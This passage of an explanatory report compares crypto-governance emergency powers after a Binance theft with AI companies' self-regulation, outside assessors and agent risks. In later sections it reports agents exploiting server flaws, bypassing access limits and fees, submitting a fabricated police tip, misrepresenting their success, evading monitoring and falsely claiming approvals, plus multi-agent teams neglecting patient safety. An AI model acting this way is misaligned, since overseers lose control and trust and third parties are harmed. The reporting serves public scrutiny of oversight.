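Arbitrum's DAO had to vote on returning its share. By 2 December, holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favor, just over the quorum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December, and a delay of at least 18 days follows a successful vote. Binance must also agree to cover the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and the company that develops Arbitrum against legal claims. The price of ether had fallen by about a third in the five weeks since the freeze,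 so the rightful owner will get back ether worth much less than when it was stolen.

### Why the totals differ

Every firm that traced the Binance theft published its own figures:

| Source | Stolen | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | About $6.3 billion | $2.54 billion at 23:35 UTC on 29 October, later about $3 billion |
| TRM Labs | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion at 00:30 UTC on 30 October |
| Chainalysis | About $6.4 billion | About $2.8 billion |
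| Elliptic | $6.43 billion | 44%, or about $2.8 billion |

Elliptic's figures come from Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). Tether's chief executive gave a total of $1.567 billion, and TRM later counted about $1.77 billion. The totals differ partly because issuers kept freezing tokens for hours.

Dollar values also depend on the bitcoin price used. *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) reports that bitcoin fell to $76,368 after the theft and then recovered to $78,434. That difference changes the value of the hackers' 18,270 bitcoin by about $38 million. Firms may also define "frozen" differently. World Liberty Financial blocked its stablecoin in the hackers' wallet and in one of Binance's own compromised wallets, and a firm could reasonably count the tokens in Binance's wallet or leave them out.

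Annual totals differ more. For 2025, Chainalysis counted about $3.4 billion in thefts and TRM about $2.9 billion. Chainalysis included roughly $700 million taken from individuals' personal wallets, while TRM's figure covered about 150 larger hacks. Neither total is wrong, but comparing one firm's 2025 figure with another's 2026 figure could suggest a trend that results only from their different definitions.

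### Where thieves get in

TRM attributed about three-quarters of the losses it counted for 2025 to attacks on what it calls infrastructure, which includes private keys, wallet software and the systems that control access to them. The Bybit theft accounts for much of that share. Bybit's staff approved the fraudulent transfer because hackers had compromised a developer at its wallet supplier and altered what the staff saw on their screens. Without Bybit, infrastructure attacks still account for about half of the total.

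TRM attributes $7.4 billion of 2026's thefts to North Korea, and the Binance and KelpDAO thefts make up about nine-tenths of that. *Arbitrum DAO Votes to Unlock $70 Million for Kelp DAO Exploit Relief*, from Whale Alert, reports that LayerZero, which supplied KelpDAO's bridge software, blamed compromised nodes, the computers that supply information about a blockchain. LayerZero also blamed KelpDAO for relying on a single verifier to confirm transfers. KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's default for new projects, and that LayerZero had discussed the setup with KelpDAO and approved it. An audit that only looked for mistakes in KelpDAO's own code would have missed the problem, because the code correctly processed a false message.

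Thieves still exploit bugs in smart contracts. In 2025 they took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and more than $100 million from Balancer, whose code several firms had audited. Exchanges like Binance also hold far more money in one place than most smart contracts do, so the figures partly reflect where the money is and do not prove that audited code has become safe. They still suggest that a project that spends its whole security budget on audits is neglecting its staff's laptops and its suppliers.

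### The risks of an off switch

The best argument for emergency powers is that they kept North Korea from spending $2.7 billion. A token vote or a lawsuit would have taken weeks, and the hackers converted $325 million in 20 minutes. The dangers of these powers are harder to measure because they are mostly hypothetical so far.

The most ordinary risk of a freeze is a mistake. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, points out that not every wallet the issuers targeted belonged to the hackers. Stolen tokens pass quickly through exchanges and traders, and someone who accepted them in good faith can have her balance frozen. An issuer that acts within minutes cannot hear her side first, but it could promise to hear it within days and publish its reasons. That would take away little of the speed that makes a freeze useful.

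A company could also freeze tokens for political reasons. World Liberty Financial has ties to President Trump's family, and his administration decides whom the United States sanctions. There is no sign that the company misused its power when it froze tokens linked to North Korea in October. But critics of a president might hesitate to keep their savings in a token that his family's business can freeze.

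Governments can put pressure on anyone known to be able to freeze funds. Roman Storm could tell a jury that he was unable to freeze deposits in Tornado Cash's pools, but the members of Arbitrum's council can no longer make a similar claim, and their names are public. The next request may come from a government that wants a dissident's money, and a member who lives in that country would find it hard to refuse.

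These dangers are a stronger objection to the council's power than to the issuers'. People who hold USDT already depend on Tether to redeem it for dollars, and Tether can freeze only its own tokens. The council can move any asset on Arbitrum, but in the Binance theft it recovered about one-ninetieth as much as the issuers did. It needs broad powers to repair flaws quickly, but it does not obviously need the same unlimited discretion to take a particular person's assets, and the DAO could write a narrower rule for that.

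The power to move anyone's assets, like the power to halt an AI model, also attracts attackers. Requiring nine of the council's twelve members to sign protects against separate hacks, but adds little protection if one false transaction can fool everybody. If each member had a 10 percent chance of being hacked, independently of the others, the chance of nine or more being hacked would be about one in six million. But the risks are not independent, because the members all check and sign the same transaction, which Arbitrum's contributors prepare. According to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), the members sign with Safe, the wallet software that Bybit's staff were using when hackers deceived them. Members could check each transaction on separate machines with different software. That takes time, but the council spent about two days on the KelpDAO freeze and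 could have spared another hour.

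## How AI developers police themselves

The companies that train the most powerful AI models mostly wrote their own rules and chose their own overseers, whereas Arbitrum's token holders elect the council that can freeze their assets and can vote to change its rules. The AI companies published policies for dangerous models and designed boards that were supposed to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and within five days agreed to take him back. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and dropped that promise in February 2026. In late 2026 both companies let outside assessors work inside them to check their work, on terms that allow the companies to keep some evidence out of the published findings.

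### Rules that their authors can rewrite

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks trigger which precautions. Anthropic published the first major one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company is supposed to add safeguards, such as blocking certain questions about pathogens and tightening security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and removing the block.

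| Safeguard | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Its executives and board, and to some extent California's attorney general | The policy sets no penalty; state law allows fines of up to $1 million |
| OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI | The two boards, under the eye of two state attorneys general | The Foundation and the attorneys general | The Foundation can replace directors; the attorneys general can go to court |
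| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A large enough majority of shareholders, even if the trustees object | The trustees | The trustees can replace the directors they chose |
| Outside assessors | The developer and the assessor, by agreement | The same two parties | The assessor can complain in public |

Anthropic designed its trust in 2023 so that trustees who own no shares in the company would eventually choose most of its directors. The shareholders' power to amend the trust is intended for emergencies, but it means the trustees keep their authority only as long as enough investors accept it.

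The state fines come from a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The developers still decide what goes into it. Anthropic wrote a separate document to meet this requirement. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who complains that the document is weaker than the company's main policy and has no binding rules for models that only its own staff use.

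Promises made outside a framework are even easier to break. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control future AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. The team's two leaders resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team, and nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge.

### Five days at OpenAI

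On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They clearly had the authority to do so, because the board of the OpenAI nonprofit controlled the company. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019, when it needed money for computers, it set up a subsidiary that could take investments. Profits above a cap, which was 100 times the investment for the earliest backers, would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and did not have a seat on the board.

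The directors gave staff and investors almost no further explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group and was ready to hire anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday the company announced a deal for Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

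OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and nobody showed that they had used it unlawfully. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how a board would fare if it dismissed a chief executive over a dangerous model.

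The employees and Microsoft held the real power because together they could rebuild the company somewhere else. The employees knew how to train the models, and Microsoft supplied the computers and had rights to much of the technology. A DAO's software carries out any proposal that wins a vote, as Compound's members discovered, but OpenAI's directors depended on people who refused to carry out their decision.

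Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many of them probably trusted Altman as well, and the board told them nothing that might have changed their minds. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the next year that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she had been able to say this on the Friday, some employees might have hesitated, though her account seems unlikely to have outweighed both the share sale and Microsoft's offer.

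### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. But state attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed those in Delaware and California not to object. After talks with them, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October.

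The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. At a $500 billion valuation, the Foundation's share was worth $130 billion. Investors' profits were no longer capped. The Foundation controls the company through a right to appoint and remove its directors, which does not depend on its shares. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. On questions of safety, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

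On paper, these powers are about as strong as those the board had in 2023, and they have some of the same weaknesses. When the restructuring took effect, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. Employees could still threaten to leave. But the role of the attorneys general had changed. A letter from 700 employees cannot force them to resign, and they obtained written commitments from the company that they can go to court over.

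### What became of the promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly out of concern about safety. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they were and listed safeguards for each level. Under the policy, the company would pause training or delay release if it could not provide the safeguards its models required.

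| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The first version promises a pause if safeguards are not ready |
| October 2024 | A rewrite ties safeguards to specific abilities and leaves more to the company's judgment |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows a security standard about a week before applying it for the first time |
| February 2026 | Version 3 drops the promise to pause alone and introduces regular risk reports |
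| By August 2026 | Anthropic revises its thresholds for AI-driven research and for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| November 2026 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress |

In May 2025, the company removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that hold the models, from the threats the standard had to address. It had a reasonable argument that such people are extremely hard to stop, but it had known that in 2023 and changed the rule when it was about to apply.

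Version 3 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved most of the strict requirements into the second group. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors carried on. Time reported that the company still promised to delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic would judge both conditions itself, so it could continue if it believed that it was behind a competitor or that the danger was modest.

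Kaplan's argument is serious. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, developers who take fewer precautions will lead the field. But this was just as true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and critics complained that people had relied on it when making important decisions. Unlike Werbach's Odysseus, who could not untie himself when he heard the Sirens, Anthropic's board could always change the policy, so the promise was only a public statement that would be embarrassing to withdraw and was never binding.

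### A low risk and a weak argument

Anthropic's main substitute for the fixed rules is the risk report, in which it argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders can then examine the argument. Anthropic tried this before the policy required it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) put the risk of catastrophe from the company's models acting on harmful aims of their own at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

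In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February 2026 report's claim that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said that the report's evidence could not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Small surveys can easily miss a minority view. If one researcher in ten thought that a model could replace a colleague, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19 percent of the time, since $0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$. Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the fact that nobody had reported the model automating an important field in the months since its release.

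Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) made a much longer argument. According to its contents page, it claimed that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if the models did misbehave. The report also included a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI.

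METR reviewed this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk as of July was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They read a version with examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

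It matters a lot which part of the argument keeps the risk low. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause it (with probability $c$), that would try to ($m$, if it is able) and that gets past the safeguards ($u$, if it tries). Then

$$\text{risk} = c \times m \times u$$

The following numbers are invented:

| | Able ($c$) | Would try ($m$) | Gets past safeguards ($u$) | Risk now | Risk if $c$ rises to 100% |
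|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Company B | 100% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Both companies can truthfully report a risk of one in a thousand, but Company A's risk grows a hundredfold as its models improve. By METR's account, Anthropic in July was more like Company A, relying most on the one factor it was working to change.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but did neither. METR changed some wording after hearing from the company, though Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions stayed the same.

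### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Many safety researchers worry about AI that speeds up AI research, because dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this. In discussing that threshold, the August report publicly stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company's central estimate was just under 2. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Research that would have taken 24 months takes 12 at a speed-up of exactly 2, and about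 12 months and 6 days at 1.97. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public report would have thought the threshold was further off than it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

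Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under the policy, an expected speed-up counts as much as an observed one, so the filing does not contradict the August report outright. Counting expectations also makes the threshold more cautious, because the warning can come before the speed-up happens.

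The warning did not require a pause, since version 3 of the safety policy had removed the unilateral promise to stop. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in such a filing, which is a stronger sanction than anything in the policy. The right to sue protects them against being misled about the risk, but it does nothing to reduce that risk.

### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic for its preliminary assessment of the company's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

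Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. A company's staff often use a model long before the public does, and it could do harm during that time. The danger also depends on factors that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company monitors every use and how the company responds to warnings. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than usual.

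In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving assessors employee-level access, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Both companies also signed a White House accord on AI that includes outside evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six people from METR had started work. They have company laptops, desks and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic's other assessors have less access and more limited rights to publish.

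The terms of the November assessment of research speed were broader than those categories. They let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a good reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would probably help them, but a company trying to protect its lead would give the same reason. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

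OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, each with a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

| Assessor | Task | Stated terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
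| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; unpaid |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to find problems during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

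The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo's conditions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to disclose such limits as essential to the arrangement.

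Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the terms Transluce accepted. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models, which the public knows least about. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's Foundation, which can stop a release, will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

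Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Conversations help assessors learn what to ask about, and those who see only the documents they request are likely to miss problems they haven't thought of. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not fulfill Altman's pledge.

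### Examiners without a regulator

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies and share a building with a few of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

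The point about authority is correct, and several bills in Congress would address it by making outside checks compulsory. Gyges also suspects an attempt to evade oversight, but METR's record since then counts against that. METR said publicly that the company's case was far from adequate and that the company's models might have crossed a threshold that the company said they had not. An assessor can therefore reach independent conclusions and still depend on the company for access. That dependence would matter most if the assessor found a reason for an expensive delay, because it could only publish the finding and hope that somebody with more power acted.

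### The developers' case

The developers' best argument for revising their policies is that nobody in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 would be like. A fixed list of tests soon goes out of date, and a company that keeps following it may focus on a danger that has turned out to be minor. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei defends the changes to Anthropic's policy as necessary flexibility. The need for flexibility justifies replacing a bad test with a better one, but it is a weaker reason to let the company being tested approve the replacement. Regulators also revise their rules, but in the United States they usually have to publish a draft and answer objections first. The SEC, for example, invited comments on its crypto proposal.

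Amodei also argues that Anthropic has made real sacrifices. It supported the California law when regulation was unpopular, put strong safeguards against biological misuse on its models, and delayed the release of a powerful model. He believes that a leading company can push its rivals toward better habits by showing that they are possible, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI adopted its framework three months after Anthropic did and began using embedded assessors one month after. But OpenAI's terms for the assessors were weaker, and Anthropic has since dropped the part of its own framework that would have required the largest sacrifice.

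The companies also disclose mistakes they could have kept quiet. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, describes a series of mistakes that Anthropic reported about itself in August, including a case in which AI agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, gives it credit for disclosing them. Few of the crypto projects that lost their customers' money had disclosed as much beforehand.

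AI developers also let critics publish. Anthropic had the power to block the October review but released it without redactions. That is good evidence of how it treated one critical report, but the public could not easily have known if it had vetoed another. Anthropic's new agreement with METR removes the veto, and with it that doubt, for as long as Anthropic keeps the agreement.

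## AI agents that act and spend for people

The AI models that METR and other assessors study inside AI companies also work for millions of customers as agents. They browse, write code, send email and spend money with little supervision of each step. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real murder, and that the company had taken more than two months to notice. Nobody lost money in that incident. An agent has no assets, so when one causes a loss, a court has to decide which of the people and companies involved should pay, and there are few precedents.

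### What an agent needs in order to act

An agent is a model plus a program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a task, carries out the action the model picks, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next action. Suppose a woman wants an agent to book her a train ticket. The agent needs an account with the railway and a credential to access it. Her password would work, but a token that allows only bookings and that she can cancel later is safer. The agent also needs a card or wallet to pay with, and rules about how much it may spend and when it must get her approval.

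A user buying a ticket through an AI agent can write "spend no more than $100" in her instructions, or give the agent a card that declines anything over $100. The card enforces the limit even if the model ignores the instructions, but it can't tell whether a $90 ticket is to the right city. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is closer to the card. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated to September 2026, describes how the user issues a verifiable digital mandate that limits what the agent may spend.

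OpenAI and Meta offer consumers personal agents, called Dots and Muse. Businesses are adopting agents too. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40 percent of business applications would include agents for particular tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent. Even if the forecast is right, an application can include an agent that few customers trust with money.

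### Wallets and registries

A bank opens accounts for people and companies after checking who they are, but a crypto wallet needs only a private key, which a program can generate for itself. Crypto companies therefore present their technology as the natural way for agents to pay. In May 2025, Coinbase introduced x402, a standard for such payments. For example, an agent requests a weather record from a website. The site responds with a price of one cent, the agent pays in a stablecoin and repeats the request, and the site sends the record. A card payment that small makes little sense because card processors often charge a fixed fee of around 30 cents.

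An agent that deals with strangers also needs a way to judge them. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on Ethereum in January 2026, sets up three public registries. One gives each agent an identity token linked to a description, another records feedback about agents, and the third records checks of agents' work.

By September 2026, Shen and colleagues had counted 530,266 registered identities on 16 blockchains and 432,913 x402 payments on Base, a network built on Ethereum. They concluded that the economic activity behind these standards was still limited. A registered identity shows only that somebody created an entry. One person could register 1,000 agents and have each praise all the others, which would produce 999,000 good reviews without a single customer. Readers could ignore reviews that came without a payment, but the same person could also have the agents pay one another. The registry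 of checks looks more useful if the checker is a firm with a reputation to lose. Most of the protection would then come from an institution, the firm, and the registry would keep a record of it.

Investors have been more enthusiastic than users. The survey counts 979 tokens from projects that combine crypto and AI agents, worth $16 billion in total, and the top tenth hold 91 percent of that value. Some of the largest belong to general-purpose blockchains such as NEAR Protocol, so the total is a poor measure of what agents are worth. Of 275 such tokens that had a market value in April 2025, 195 still traded 17 months later, and the group had lost 36 percent of its value. Agents trade in decentralized finance, but the survey describes their role in running DAOs as largely a plan.

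Many of the field's own researchers are also cautious. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) conclude that crypto and AI are "in the very early stages of meaningful integration". So far, crypto companies have mostly shown that agents can pay through blockchains, and the researchers want figures showing that this is cheaper or easier than using ordinary payment systems. They also warn of autonomous agents that nobody can stop. Newer Ethereum wallets let an owner give an agent narrow authority and withdraw it, but a developer could instead give the agent the only key. Nobody could then stop the agent, just as nobody can stop Tornado Cash's pools, and unlike those pools, the agent could decide what to do with the money.

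AI also helps people find flaws in the smart contracts that hold such money. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that AI agents in a simulation had found two unknown flaws among 2,849 recently launched contracts. A thief could have made about $3,700 from them, roughly what the search cost, and models have improved much since. Shen and colleagues point out that AI also makes it affordable for defenders to audit a contract continuously. But defenders who find a flaw first still can't fix it if nobody can change the contract.

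### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the incidents into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool.

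Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. The company notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organizations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders mostly have to take the company's word about the impact.

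Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This resembles a crypto exploit because the websites' software let the requests through. Anyone who took "code is law" as a moral claim would have to say that Claude was entitled to the data.

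In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 random web pages and told it to make up example tasks and carry them out. Late on 18 July, the model reached a police site about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up eyewitness account through the tip form. The headline of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes the instruction that should have prevented this. "Destructive" is vague, and a model could easily fail to apply it to a short form on a public website. Blocking the model from submitting any form would have been cruder but much safer.

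Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. A spam filter, rather than Anthropic's monitoring, had kept it from being forwarded to them, so as far as anyone knows it did not mislead a detective.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains Claude. Cutting off access prevents a repeat in those tests even if the new training doesn't work, but it makes the tests less realistic and doesn't affect agents that customers send onto the web.

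It is hard to say how often customers' agents do such things. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work. All six behaved worse in the tests, so incidents during tests may exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot. This was OpenAI's research, and Anthropic's models may differ.

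Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. If each session carried an independent 2 percent risk of a given problem, a programmer would have about a 64 percent chance of encountering it at least once in 50 sessions ($1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$).

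### Nine agents and nobody in charge of safety

Companies often divide a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team is as careful as one agent running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents were told to make the program catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

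No program could do both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. If the program treats $n$ patients, the average cost in dollars is

$$\frac{4000n + 500(100 - n)}{100} = 500 + 35n$$

The budget therefore allows 14 treatments, enough for half the sepsis cases if the program never treats the wrong person. Catching 95 percent of cases takes at least 27 treatments, at $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between staying within the budget and catching 95 percent. The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

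Each team had a manager, which split the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not send one another messages. A second task was to recommend 50 news articles out of 90, when half were misinformation and the most popular ones were mostly false. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score fell below the single agent's:

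| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company could not have predicted either result by testing a single agent or by testing a team on the other task.

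To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another model check the transcripts of the sepsis runs for whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would miss sick patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviors. The behaviors were less common in teams because each coder tended to keep to its own part. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, after experiments in which people were slower to help a stranger when they believed others were present.

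The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the same behaviors clearly explained part of the gap for only one model. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for what it recorded.

A group chat and several kinds of mutual review did not reliably help. Teams did better when the manager named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and wrote down the safety requirements for everyone. With both measures, sepsis scores were 32 points higher than the ordinary team's. The lead seems to have helped mainly by getting someone to test and repair the whole program, while the document made the coders more cautious.

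The researchers took the single agent as the standard of good behavior, which is open to objection because the instructions did not rank the two goals, and a team that missed more cases was also closer to its budget. Most people would still prefer the single agent's choice, since the trade-off was between deaths and money. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may need different arrangements.

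Beanstalk's founders made a similar mistake when they left two odd-looking proposals to the voting system. More observers might not have helped if they had all done the same.

### A written ban and an enforced fine

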